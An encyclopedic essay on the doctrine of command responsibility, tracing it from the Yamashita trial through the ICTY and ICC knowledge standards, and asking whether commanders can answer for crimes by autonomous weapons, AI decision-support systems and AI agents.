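# Command responsibility and AI: when a superior answers for what an autonomous system does

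## What command responsibility is and why it is applied to machines

Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is a rule of international criminal law. It makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew of them, or under some versions should have known of them, and failed to prevent or punish them. Its modern history begins with the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The best-known version today is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). It covers military commanders and, on terms more favorable to the accused, civilian superiors.

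Command responsibility is unusual in criminal law, which mostly deals with what a person did and meant to do. A commander can go to prison for killings he did not order, want or foresee in any detail, committed by people who made their own decisions. The rule interests people asking who is responsible for an AI system because the usual worry is that such a system chooses its own actions, sometimes in ways nobody predicted, while the human in charge is somewhere else. Soldiers do this too, and courts have had eighty years to work out when their officers are responsible.

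### The elements

Writers count the elements differently. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, lists three, and the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a 2014 factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, has four. Splitting them into five makes it easier to see where a machine might fit badly:

1. There is a superior and a subordinate. Formal rank is not necessary.
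2. The superior has effective control over the subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish his crimes.
3. The subordinate commits an underlying crime. At the ICC that means genocide, a crime against humanity, a war crime or aggression.
4. The superior has the required knowledge. Actual knowledge always suffices. Short of that the tests compete: "had reason to know" at the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, "should have known" for military commanders under the Rome Statute.
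5. The superior fails to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent the crime, or to punish it or pass the matter to the authorities.

Whether someone counts as a superior depends mainly on effective control. In 2001 the Appeals Chamber of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, upheld the finding that Zdravko Mucić had commanded the Čelebići prison camp, although he argued that no document appointed him to the post. The finding rested on the power he had in practice. He controlled the guards, arranged transfers of detainees and had the authority to release them, and his own defence said that discipline was far better when he was there. Conversely, a title without real power may not be enough to make someone a superior.

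The duty to act continues after the crime, so an officer who learns of a massacre only the next morning can still become liable by burying the report. The ICC's trial judges treated preventing, repressing and reporting crimes as separate duties in their 2016 judgment against the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, which the appeals judges reversed two years later. Spadaro notes that, on the trial judges' approach, failure in any one of these duties may lead to liability. It is less clear whether the failure must also have contributed to the crime. The ICRC reads the case law of the earlier tribunals as requiring no direct causal link. However, Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers crimes that subordinates commit "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control, and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) interprets those words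 as requiring such a link.

### A captain and his patrol

People often confuse command responsibility with ordering a crime, strict liability, and employers' liability for their employees. To see how these differ, suppose a captain sends a patrol to search a village overnight, and the soldiers capture two villagers and shoot them.

If the captain told the patrol to bring nobody back alive, he intended the killings and is liable for ordering them under Article 25 of the Rome Statute. The prosecutor does not need to rely on command responsibility.

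Suppose instead that the captain's orders were lawful, but that a sergeant had told him that afternoon that several of the men were drunk and that two of them had beaten a prisoner the week before. The captain sent them anyway, without an officer, and asked no questions when they came back. Command responsibility covers this kind of failure. In almost the same example, the ICTY's appeals judges said that a commander who has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission, may have all the knowledge the law requires. The law does not require that someone told the captain these men would shoot the villagers.

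Lawyers disagree about what exactly the commander is guilty of. In the Halilović case of 2005, an ICTY trial chamber held that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of his subordinates' crimes, and not as though he had committed them himself. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer this reading because it punishes a person for his own fault. The wording of Article 28 of the Rome Statute supports the opposite reading, since it makes the commander responsible "for" the crimes. According to a leading commentary on the Statute cited by Spadaro, most scholars and judges now take this second view. The choice matters for machines because, if the commander's offence is his own neglect, it is easier to imagine that offence without a guilty subordinate.

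Command responsibility is not strict liability, as both the ICTY and the ICRC expressly state. For example, a captain sends out a sober, well-trained patrol with a reliable lieutenant, after briefing the men on the treatment of prisoners. The men shoot prisoners. When the captain hears about it, he has them arrested and reports the case. He has committed no crime. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, knowledge or even negligence, he could still be guilty because he was in command and his men killed.

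Some scholars want strict liability for war crimes involving AI, which would remove the need to prove fault. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss one such proposal, by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, which rests on an ICTY doctrine about joint criminal plans. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even that doctrine required the crime to be reasonably foreseeable, so it is poor support for dropping fault altogether. They add that international criminal law has traditionally treated a moral element as essential to serious crimes.

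Employers' liability is different again. Suppose the patrol were delivery drivers and the deaths a road accident. In many legal systems, the families could sue the company for damage its driver did in the course of his work, without showing that any manager had been careless. They would get compensation, but nobody would get a criminal record. The captain, by contrast, personally faces prison, and only if he was at fault, which is why the ICTY's judges declined to call superior responsibility a form of vicarious liability. The distinction is less clear in American law, which, Spadaro notes, uses the employer's principle, *respondeat superior*, to convict corporations of crimes that their agents commit within their authority and for the company's benefit. The ICC cannot convict corporations because it tries only natural persons.

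### Three kinds of system

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, observes that such systems act as both weapons and fighters, which largely explains why lawyers disagree about them.

Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* uses the common scale for degrees of autonomy. With a human "in the loop", a person must authorise lethal force, so strictly the weapon is not autonomous in the sense above. With a human "on the loop", the system can act alone while a person supervises. With the human "out of the loop", the system receives no human input after activation. Buchan and Tsagourias's example of this last category is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, although nobody used it in an armed conflict.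 The plant's network had no connection to the internet, so the worm's operators could not communicate with it once it was inside.

A decision-support system proposes targets or actions for a human to approve. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, describes such systems as assisting decision-makers at different levels of the chain of command, in logistics and intelligence as well as targeting. Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. It scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to Hamas operatives and marked those above a shifting threshold as potential targets. A human analyst formally made the decision, but according to the reports that Scharf and Bazzy draw on, analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. In these cases a commander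 could answer for the human subordinate in the ordinary way, but it is debatable how much that subordinate decides.

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself, using tools, accounts or other agents. Agents can also be used outside war. For example, a firm might give one access to its purchasing accounts and tell it to cut costs. The agent would then take most of its actions without anyone at the firm approving them, or perhaps even reading them.

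### The responsibility gap

Ordinary criminal law can deal with easy cases, such as a commander who launches an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. He is a war criminal, and Buchan and Tsagourias treat him as one. Ordinary criminal law is harder to apply when the weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complex and changing environment. If it then destroys a clinic, the commander may not have intended a crime, known that one would occur, or helped anyone else commit one.

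The Rome Statute makes this a serious obstacle. Under Article 30, a crime normally requires both intent and knowledge, and the ICC's judges have read that to exclude recklessness, the state of mind of someone who sees a risk and accepts it. But Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and Article 28 does provide otherwise, since "should have known" is enough for a military commander. Much of the interest in command responsibility comes from this lower threshold. As Spadaro recounts, prosecutors have often fallen back on the doctrine when a leader's direct part in a crime was hard to prove.

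A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a wrong for which no human can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known military version of this argument in 2007, concluding that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine itself could fairly be held responsible. In the strict sense, a gap means that the machine did something that would have been a crime if a soldier had done it, but nobody behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. A case in which forty engineers worked on a targeting system and a prosecutor cannot discover which of them ignored a warning is different, because somebody is at fault and the prosecutor lacks the evidence to identify them.

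Scholars disagree about how often a responsibility gap would arise. Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, report that some think the gap insurmountable, while others deny that it exists or propose ways to close it, often through command responsibility. Spadaro cites the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller among those who think the problem overstated. This view has some merit, because war already produces deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. A careful pilot may make an honest mistake about a target, for example, and few people call that a responsibility gap. Machines create a new problem only if they turn what used to be crimes into accidents, or make such accidents much more common.

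An article on AIhub makes a similar complaint about AI outside war, using the term "accountability vacuum" for when an AI system's ability to act exceeds the means of assigning responsibility and repairing harm. It gives three causes: no single person controls the whole chain of events, the systems act faster than people can intervene, and existing rules assume a sequence of human decisions.

### Two questions and three views

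People who propose applying command responsibility to machines may mean either that existing law already covers them or that the law should be changed to do so, with command responsibility as the model. The literature often conflates the two, but the difference matters in criminal law because Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. One could argue that this rule doesn't apply to Article 28, which sets out a form of liability and not a crime, but defence lawyers would still invoke it. Buchan and Tsagourias write that the relationship between a commander and an autonomous cyber weapon "resembles and replicates" the one between commanders and soldiers. Even if they are right, the resemblance might be a strong reason to amend the treaty but not enough to convict anyone under it.

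Scharf and Bazzy take a middle position. They deny that entirely new rules are necessary, but they want judges to adapt the old ones in a way that could make developers and procurement officers count as commanders. That is a large change to make through interpretation alone. Other writers call more openly for new law. Zamani's survey of proposals includes one by the philosopher Luciano Floridi for strict or risk-based collective liability, covering people who design, deploy or supervise an AI system when they were aware of foreseeable harm. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, instead uses the doctrine as a model for defining "meaningful human control", the degree and kind of human control over a weapon that lawful and accountable use requires. Such a standard could be useful even if no court ever convicted a commander for the acts of a machine.

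There are three main views on whether the doctrine can cover what an AI system does. The first is that an AI system can itself count as a subordinate, so a commander who fails to control it answers much as he would for soldiers. Buchan and Tsagourias take this view of autonomous cyber weapons, and Scharf and Bazzy, who use the term "digital subordinates", extend it to decision-support systems. The second is that nobody needs to treat the machine as a soldier, because commanders already answer for the decision to deploy it. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) accordingly warns leaders against using machine outputs as moral cover. Spadaro defends the third view, that the doctrine cannot apply to machines because it requires a human subordinate who has committed a complete crime.

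## The trial of General Yamashita

Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines on 9 October 1944. American forces landed on Leyte eleven days later and on the main island, Luzon, in January 1945. Throughout his command, Japanese troops killed civilians and prisoners across the archipelago. The prosecution later alleged a plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas province, where it said more than 25,000 men, women and children were mistreated and killed. In Manila, soldiers and sailors killed over 8,000 unarmed people in about two weeks of February 1945. Prisoners of war starved, and military police executed suspected guerrillas after summary trials in which an officer read out the charge and then the sentence.

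Yamashita's lawyers disputed little of this. They argued that he had not ordered the crimes or known of them, and could not have stopped them.

### A general out of touch

Much of the evidence summarised in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* concerns who commanded whom. According to the defence, only 120,000 of roughly 300,000 troops on Luzon answered to Yamashita when he arrived, and the rest came under his command piecemeal over the next few months. The defence blamed the massacres in Manila on naval troops who came under his command about a month before the killing, and only for tactical purposes. He could order them to advance or retreat, but could not discipline them or replace their officers. By then he had moved his headquarters some 150 miles from Manila. He had also ordered the evacuation of the city, without success.

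Yamashita testified that he had received no reports of atrocities. He said that American attacks took up all his time, that he had never been able to inspect his units, and that his lines of communication failed one after another until "I found myself completely out of touch with the situation."

The prosecution had answers to some of the defence's arguments. Yamashita's chief of staff, Akira Muto, conceded that an officer with troops from another service under him must restrain them from wrongdoing. The army commander responsible for Manila was in contact with the city until 20 February and with Yamashita until June. Yamashita commanded the prison camps but never visited them, although guards mistreated prisoners at one camp a few hundred yards from his headquarters.

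The evidence that Yamashita actually knew was weaker. Two Filipino witnesses, who had both collaborated with the Japanese, said he had ordered the killing of the Filipino population. One claimed to have heard Yamashita confirm the order through a boy interpreter, but the boy denied this in court. The testimony of Colonel Hideo Nishiharu, Yamashita's chief legal officer, was more damaging. Nishiharu said that in December 1944 he had told the general there was no time to try a large number of suspected guerrillas, and had suggested leaving their punishment to officers working with the military police. Yamashita "just nodded", and about 600 people were killed. Yamashita and Muto both denied that Nishiharu had made any such report, and the judges never said whom they believed.

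### The charge and the verdict

The US Army served the charge on 25 September 1945, three weeks after Yamashita surrendered. The charge alleged that he had "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander to control" his troops, "permitting them to commit brutal atrocities and other high crimes". It did not allege that he had ordered the crimes or known about them. The prosecution supplied 64 particulars on 8 October and another 59 when the trial opened in Manila on 29 October. A military commission of five American officers, none of them a lawyer, heard 286 witnesses and received 423 exhibits in less than six weeks.

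Before the evidence began, the defence asked the commission to dismiss the case. The *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* records counsel's protest that the army was accusing their client "solely of having been something", namely the commander. The prosecutor replied in his opening address that the crimes were so notorious that Yamashita must have known of them if he had made any effort to do his job. If he did not know, it was "because he took affirmative action not to know". By the end of the trial the prosecutor was also calling it a clear case of criminal negligence and arguing that the pattern of killings showed planning from above. The commission never had to choose between these different accusations.

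The commission convicted Yamashita on 7 December and sentenced him to hang. Its president said it would be "absurd" to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But if such crimes are widespread and the commander makes no "effective attempt" to "discover and control" them, he may be criminally liable, depending on the circumstances. The commission found that Yamashita's troops had committed atrocities throughout the islands, often under the supervision of officers, and that he had "failed to provide effective control" of them "as was required by the circumstances". It did not specify what he should have done differently.

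### What the Supreme Court decided

Yamashita's lawyers petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court for habeas corpus, a procedure for testing whether a detention is lawful. On 4 February 1946 the Court turned them down by six votes to two, with Justice Robert Jackson taking no part. It held that the army could lawfully create the commission, and that the commission could sit after the fighting ended because there was not yet a formal peace. It also held that the limits Congress had placed on evidence in military trials did not protect an enemy combatant in Yamashita's position, and that the army had no duty to notify the neutral state representing Japan of the trial.

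The case became famous for its holding that the charge described a violation of the law of war. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the majority, reasoned that the law would largely fail to protect civilians and prisoners if the commander of an invading army could neglect them with impunity. He also relied on treaties, including the 1907 Hague rule that a lawful force must have a commander "responsible for his subordinates". From these he derived a duty to protect prisoners and civilians by taking "such measures as were within his power and appropriate in the circumstances".

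The words "within his power" limit the duty. Stone cited an American military order of 1901 under which an officer was not guilty of failing to prevent a murder unless he had the power to prevent it. But the Court did not ask whether Yamashita had that power. "We do not weigh the evidence," Stone wrote, leaving the officers in Manila to judge what measures Yamashita had taken and whether they were enough. He added that nobody claimed the commission had blamed Yamashita for failing to do things beyond his control, which is odd, because the defence had spent much of the trial arguing that control was impossible.

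The Court upheld the commission's authority and the charge, but made no finding of its own on whether Yamashita knew of the crimes or could have stopped them. General Douglas MacArthur confirmed the sentence three days later, and the army hanged Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

### The dissents

Justice Frank Murphy accepted that the atrocities had happened and that those responsible deserved punishment. He objected that nobody had charged Yamashita with taking part in them, ordering them, condoning them or even knowing about them. He rewrote the charge as a speech in which the victorious Americans tell Yamashita that they have done everything possible to wreck his communications and his control over his men, and that they have succeeded. They then condemn him for losing control while they were destroying it, and judge his performance by "the disorganization which we ourselves created in large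 part".

Murphy also had a legal argument, which the U.S. Supreme Court's majority did not really answer. The treaties Stone cited did not cover a commander's duties while a superior force is destroying his army. Without an agreed standard, the victor has to invent one and apply it to the man he has just beaten, and Murphy thought vengeance would probably be the main influence on the judgment. The American precedents he found, from the Philippine war of 1900 and 1901, involved officers who had ordered crimes, or who knew a crime was coming and had the power to stop it. He conceded that "some element of knowledge or direct connection" would have made Yamashita's case entirely different. He warned that without it, no one in command was safe, "from sergeant to general", and perhaps not a future president either.

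This argument is strong for Manila in February 1945, where doomed troops barely under Yamashita's command did much of the killing. It is weaker for the prison camps, and weaker still for the suspected guerrillas whom the military police executed in December 1944, before the Americans had landed on Luzon. Units that kill methodically under their own officers also don't look much like an army falling apart. The ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, an abridgement for teaching, asks whether it is militarily unrealistic to excuse commanders under constant assault. One worry is that such an exemption would apply in many of the battles where civilians are in most danger.

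Justice Wiley Rutledge agreed with Murphy about the charge but wrote mainly about the trial. The defence had three weeks to investigate the first 64 particulars and three days' notice of the other 59, and the commission refused its requests for more time. The rules let the commission admit anything it thought helpful, including hearsay at several removes and statements by people the defence could not cross-examine. The prosecution showed a film whose soundtrack described it as "evidence which will convict". Rutledge also accepted defence counsel's claim that affidavits and depositions were the only proof of Yamashita's knowledge. The claim seems too strong, since Nishiharu testified about what Yamashita knew, but Rutledge could examine only parts of the record.

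Rutledge's objection to the word "permitting" was stronger. The word could mean that Yamashita knew of the crimes and let them happen, or merely that he did not prevent them. Rutledge found the same ambiguity in the charge, the evidence and the findings, and concluded that one could not tell which offence the commission had convicted Yamashita of. Rutledge thought this intolerable in a capital case. "Mass guilt we do not impute to individuals," he wrote, at least without proof that a man took part in the crimes or knowingly failed to prevent them.

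A week later, in *Application of Homma* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the Yamashita ruling to reject a similar petition from another Japanese general, Masaharu Homma. Justice Murphy dissented, warning of "a procession of judicial lynchings".

### What the case stands for

Lawyers and historians still disagree about why the commission convicted Yamashita. Some say it imposed strict liability, punishing him for his position alone. Others think it inferred from the scale of the crimes that he must have known about them, and others that it convicted him of negligence for not finding out.

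The commission's wording is hard to read as strict liability. It expressly refused to treat a commander as guilty whenever his soldiers are, and it asked whether he had made an effective attempt to discover and control the crimes. The Supreme Court also limited a commander's duty to measures within his power. A critic can fairly object that the result was still strict liability, since neither body identified anything Yamashita could have done. That objection applies to how the commission used its rule, but it does not show that the rule itself was one of strict liability.

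Inferred knowledge has better support. The commission recounted evidence that the crimes were so extensive that Yamashita must have "wilfully permitted" or "secretly ordered" them. However, it was summarising the prosecution's case there, and its formal findings do not mention knowledge. They are closer to negligence, and his own lawyers read them that way after the trial. The *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* summarises a plea for clemency in which five of them argued that the commission had found "unintentional ordinary negligence" at worst and had "created a new crime". They also cited the commission's remark that Japanese senior commanders seemed to "operate in a vacuum" compared with American generals. Even if that was true, they said, nobody should hang a general for following the customs of his own army.

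A. Frank Reel, one of the defence lawyers, wrote a 1949 book for a wider public arguing that the conviction was a grave injustice to a man who had not known of the crimes. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, published the best-known defence of the verdict in 1973. He thought the dissenting justices had accepted the defence's version of the facts too readily. He pointed to the number of atrocities and victims, how widely the killings spread, how similar their methods were, and how often officers supervised them. In Manila the killers had gathered victims in large buildings, dug graves in advance and brought gasoline to burn the bodies, sometimes under written orders. Parks added that Yamashita, as military governor, also had a special duty to the population.

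Parks argued that the commission could have found from this evidence that Yamashita ordered the crimes, learned of them and acquiesced, or learned of them and failed to act. Otherwise, he argued, it could have found neglect so extreme that it amounted to acquiescence. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and the Doctrine of Command Responsibility* credits him with showing that the case was "an important and defensible step" rather than an aberration.

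Parks makes a good case that a careful court could have convicted Yamashita, but he is less successful in showing what this court convicted him of. He offers four possible grounds for the verdict, which rather confirms Rutledge's point that the findings leave the ground unclear. Negligence probably fits the commission's language best, meaning that Yamashita failed to find out about the crimes and intervene, although the commission's members may well have privately believed that he knew.

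The phrase "knew or should have known", which people often associate with the case, does not appear in the commission's judgment or, it seems, in the Supreme Court's opinions. The nearest wording is in the army's legal review, written two days after the verdict, which concluded that Yamashita "knew or had the means to know" of the crimes. The UN War Crimes Commission used almost the same words in its commentary, while admitting that the law was unsettled. "Should have known" became established through later law. The US Army's 1956 field manual covered a commander who "should have knowledge" of his troops' crimes, and the Rome Statute of 1998 uses the exact phrase. The International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer* includes the claim that modern American law rests on a "Yamashita Standard" laid down by the Supreme Court. The Court did not set a test of knowledge, so the label is misleading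 if it suggests one.

### Forces that act on their own

Yamashita's isolation from his forces is the part of the case most useful for thinking about autonomous systems. He had given them broad orders, including one to suppress armed guerrillas. He then lost touch with many of them, and they went on choosing whom to kill. If the law requires only what is within a commander's power, his liability depends heavily on when a court measures that power. He may have had very little during the massacre in Manila.

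Quincy Wright, an American professor of international law whom the UN War Crimes Commission quotes in the *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, thought commanders must discipline their forces so well beforehand that they will obey the rules even when battle has largely removed any practical means of controlling them. The prosecutor in Manila had made a similar argument, comparing a commander to someone in charge of a "dangerous instrumentality", who must take the care needed to protect other people. He said that if Yamashita could not control his troops, he should have told his superiors so that they could relieve him.

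Wright's standard is harsh on Yamashita. He took over poorly trained troops, some of whom he never saw, and he told the court that the American attack began nine days later. The standard would be easier to justify against an officer who launches a drone knowing that it will soon be out of contact, because he chose to lose contact, while the Americans forced isolation on Yamashita. But if the enemy cuts the link, Murphy's objection applies again.

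## How later tribunals defined what a superior must know

The Yamashita case left open what a commander must know before he is guilty of his soldiers' crimes. Courts and diplomats have since given different answers. Some have required actual knowledge of the crime, while others would find him guilty even if he had no information, provided that a diligent officer would have found out. Most of the argument is about commanders who had some warning and did not follow it up.

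### The trials of the late 1940s

In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg gave judgment in the Hostages case on Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other German generals who had served in south-eastern Europe, where German troops executed thousands of civilians in reprisal for partisan attacks. Some of the generals denied knowing the contents of reports sent to their headquarters. The judges held that such reports are made for the commander's benefit, so he cannot ordinarily plead ignorance of them. Amnesty International's *Amicus Curiae Observations on Superior Responsibility* (2009), a brief to the ICC, quotes their conclusion that a commander who fails to obtain complete information is "in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence".

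Amnesty cites this as a sign that earlier courts expected commanders to look for information even when nothing had put them on notice, but that may claim more than the case supports. The generals had reports, and the judges mainly blamed them for ignoring those reports or for not asking for more information when a report was plainly incomplete.

In the High Command case, against Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and other senior officers, the judges made more allowance for the size of modern armies. They accepted that a high commander cannot follow every detail and may usually assume that his subordinates act lawfully. He is guilty only if he committed a "personal dereliction", which means that either the crime is directly traceable to him or his failure to supervise was criminally negligent. Such negligence must show a "wanton, immoral disregard" that amounts to acquiescence. This standard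 mostly concerns how badly the commander behaved, and it is vague about how much he had to know.

The clearest early negligence test comes from the trial in Tokyo of Admiral Soemu Toyoda, a former commander of the Japanese fleet. The tribunal asked whether he knew of the atrocities or, with ordinary diligence, should have learned of them. It acquitted him in 1949.

### Captain Medina

Captain Ernest Medina commanded the American company that killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam on 16 March 1968. At his court-martial in 1971, the military judge told the panel that it could convict Medina as a commander only if he actually knew that his men were killing civilians, or were about to, and wrongfully failed to act. The judge said that being nearby was not enough. The panel acquitted Medina.

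The judge in Medina's trial required the prosecution to prove actual knowledge, which neither the army's 1956 field manual nor its legal review of Yamashita's case required. This may partly be because Medina was on trial for manslaughter under American military law, but it is hard not to suspect that armies prefer a more forgiving test for their own officers.

Some scholars still argue, based on how states treat their own commanders, that customary international law requires actual knowledge, but the modern international tribunals have not agreed. In *Reason to know in the international law of command responsibility*, Fellmeth and Crawford argue that conflicting precedents have left the law unclear. This uncertainty has practical effects. Fellmeth and Crawford find it troubling that an Australian Defence Force report on alleged crimes in Afghanistan concluded that commanders who had failed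 to investigate suspicious behaviour by their subordinates did not warrant further investigation themselves.

### Information in the commander's possession

The first detailed treaty rule came in 1977, in Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Superiors can be responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach, and they failed to take all feasible measures within their power. A commander who never drew the obvious conclusion can therefore be liable, but only if he had the information. Read literally, the article also requires that the information support a conclusion, not merely a suspicion.

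The 1993 statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal has shorter wording. Article 7(3), which Human Rights Watch's *Command Responsibility (Article 7(3))* reproduces in full, covers a superior who "knew or had reason to know" of the crimes. The Rwanda tribunal's statute uses the same phrase. The phrase could mean that the commander had some warning, or that he had good reason to investigate. According to *The Mens Rea of Superior Responsibility as Developed by ICTY Jurisprudence* (2004), the trial chambers in the Čelebići and Blaškić cases adopted opposite readings.

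In 1998, the trial judges in Čelebići, the prison camp case, used Article 86(2) as their guide. They required information that put the superior on notice of a risk of crimes by showing that he needed to investigate further. The appeals judges agreed in 2001 and held that neglecting to acquire knowledge is not in itself an offence under the statute.

The tribunals, however, took a broad view of what counts as information, which helped the prosecution. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a digest by the body that took over the tribunals' remaining work, sets out the main passages. The information can be oral or written, and it does not have to come through a formal reporting system or mention any particular crime. What a commander knows about his men's training, their character or the tactical situation may be enough. He does not need to have read the information, as long as it was provided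 or available to him.

The judges seem to have equated information "available" to a superior with information "in the possession of" a superior, though the two are not quite the same. A report filed at a brigade headquarters fifty miles away may be available to a general if he asks for it, but it is not in his possession as a report in his in-tray would be. The more broadly a tribunal interprets "available", the closer this test comes to a duty to find out.

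### General Blaškić and negligence

Tihomir Blaškić commanded Croat forces in central Bosnia during their war with the Bosnian Muslim army. In March 2000 a trial chamber convicted him on nineteen counts and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. It found that he had ordered the crimes and had, in any event, failed as a commander to prevent or punish them.

The trial judges said they would not hold ignorance against a commander who had exercised due diligence. But they held that a commander had reason to know if his ignorance was "the result of negligence in the discharge of his duties". On this view, a commander could be liable without any warning if he had been careless about staying informed.

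Blaškić's lawyers objected that this created new crimes such as "negligent murder" and "negligent persecutions", since all the underlying crimes in the case required more than negligence. The prosecution conceded that the trial judges were wrong if they meant that "had reason to know" included "should have known", but argued that any such error made no difference because none of the judges' findings depended on it alone.

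In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić* (2004), the appeals judges rejected the negligence reading and held that Čelebići had settled the matter. They also endorsed a 2002 ruling in the Rwanda tribunal's case against Ignace Bagilishema, a local mayor, that talk of negligence in this area was likely to cause "confusion of thought". (They went on to overturn most of Blaškić's convictions, largely because of new evidence, and cut his sentence to nine years.)

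The Blaškić appeal judgment describes staying informed as one of a commander's duties, and nobody in these cases denied that. The question was whether breaching this duty is enough for a criminal conviction. The Bagilishema judgment suggested that some breaches call for military discipline instead.

The appeals judges also rejected negligence less completely than their language suggests. If a general has an alarming report and carelessly fails to see its importance, most people would call him negligent, and he is liable under Čelebići. The Bagilishema judges accepted liability for "culpably or wilfully disregarding" one's duties, and culpable disregard that is not wilful sounds a lot like serious negligence. The two sides actually disagree about the commander who received no warning because he never set up a way to receive one.

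### How alarming the information must be

The next dispute was about how strong a warning has to be. General Pavle Strugar commanded the Yugoslav army forces that attacked Srđ, a hill above Dubrovnik, on 6 December 1991. During the attack, his artillery unlawfully shelled the city's Old Town.

Strugar had plenty of warning. His forces had shelled the Old Town without authorisation in October and again in November. A unit that had probably taken part in the November shelling was now deployed around Srđ, under the same commander and with substantial artillery. Strugar knew that earlier orders had failed to stop the shelling and that nobody had been disciplined for it.

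The trial judges accepted that there was "a real and obvious prospect" of more shelling. Yet they found Strugar's knowledge met the test only once the attack had begun, because before then the evidence had not shown a "substantial likelihood" of unlawful shelling. They also doubted whether further investigation beforehand would have left him better informed.

In 2008 the ICTY's appeals judges held that this test was too strict. It was enough that Strugar had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". He could have checked whether his subordinates understood the order to attack Srđ and the existing ban on shelling the Old Town, and whether they were inclined to obey them. The judges found that he had the required knowledge from midnight, before the attack started.

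The change of a few hours mattered because, as the prosecution argued, it was the difference between a duty to prevent the shelling and a duty to intervene once it was fully under way. The appeals judges' approach seems right, because if a commander could wait until a crime was likely, his duty to prevent it would often begin too late to be of much use.

But past crimes do not automatically count as sufficient warning. In another 2008 judgment, the appeals chamber considered the case of Amir Kubura, a Bosnian army officer who knew that his men had plundered one area in June 1993 and had not punished them. The trial judges had inferred that he must have expected them to plunder again. The appeals judges rejected that inference, but found that orders he received on 4 November were alarming enough to require him to inquire further about plunder in the town of Vareš. They added that soldiers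 are likely to take a failure to punish them as acceptance of what they did, which makes new crimes more likely.

According to a Case Matrix Network digest, judges at the Rwanda tribunal used the same test in the case of Augustin Bizimungu, the former army chief of staff.

### A misplaced quotation

In its discussion of ordering crimes under Article 7(1) of the statute, the Blaškić appeal judgment says that "knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" for criminal responsibility for serious violations of the laws of war. People sometimes mistakenly cite this much-quoted sentence as a rule about command responsibility. Another digest by the Case Matrix Network correctly lists it under ordering.

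The trial judges had held that a commander is guilty of ordering a crime if he gives an order knowing that it risks crimes and accepts that risk. The appeals judges objected that this would apparently make every commander guilty whenever he issued an order, since some risk always exists. They required that the commander be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that his soldiers would commit a crime in carrying out the order. When they took up command responsibility several pages later, they did not repeat that requirement.

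The Blaškić test for ordering a crime is easily misapplied to command responsibility, because its statement that a trivial risk is not enough refers to criminal responsibility in general. Applying that statement alone is harmless, since a trivial risk would hardly justify an inquiry either. Applying the test's "substantial likelihood" requirement as well causes a problem. The prosecution in Strugar compared the trial judges' approach with the Blaškić test, and argued that it would be inconsistent to excuse a superior from taking any precautions when the risk is high enough that he should not even give the order. The appeals judges rejected "substantial likelihood" as a test for command responsibility.

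There is a good reason to have different thresholds. Someone who orders an attack sets it in motion, and the law treats him as having ordered the resulting crimes. Command responsibility requires a superior to respond to a warning, and often the first step is to ask questions. A superior can reasonably be expected to do that at a lower level of risk.

### The Rome Statute and the duty to find out

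The Rome Statute of 1998 moved back towards a negligence standard. Under Article 28(a)(i), a military commander is liable if he knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about them. According to Amnesty's brief, early drafts applied the "should have known" test to every superior, until the American delegation proposed a more lenient test for civilians.

The American representative called the military version a negligence standard and admitted that this was unusual in criminal law. He thought it was justified because a commander is in charge of "an inherently lethal force". According to Amnesty, no one objected to his description in the rest of the debate. His reason applies about as well to an armed drone as to an infantry battalion, although the delegates were talking about commanders of soldiers.

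The ICC first interpreted the article in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had fought in the Central African Republic while, according to his lawyers, he stayed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. International Justice Monitor (2010) expected the defence to argue that Bemba had met his duty to know by receiving regular reports from the field, but that these lacked details of the alleged crimes. That could be a good defence under a test based on notice, but it is weaker if the commander also had to ask why the reports lacked those details.

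The pre-trial judges adopted the more demanding rule in the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009). In the passage Buchan and Tsagourias quote, the judges held that a superior must take steps to learn what his troops are doing, and must inquire even if he has no information about a crime at that point.

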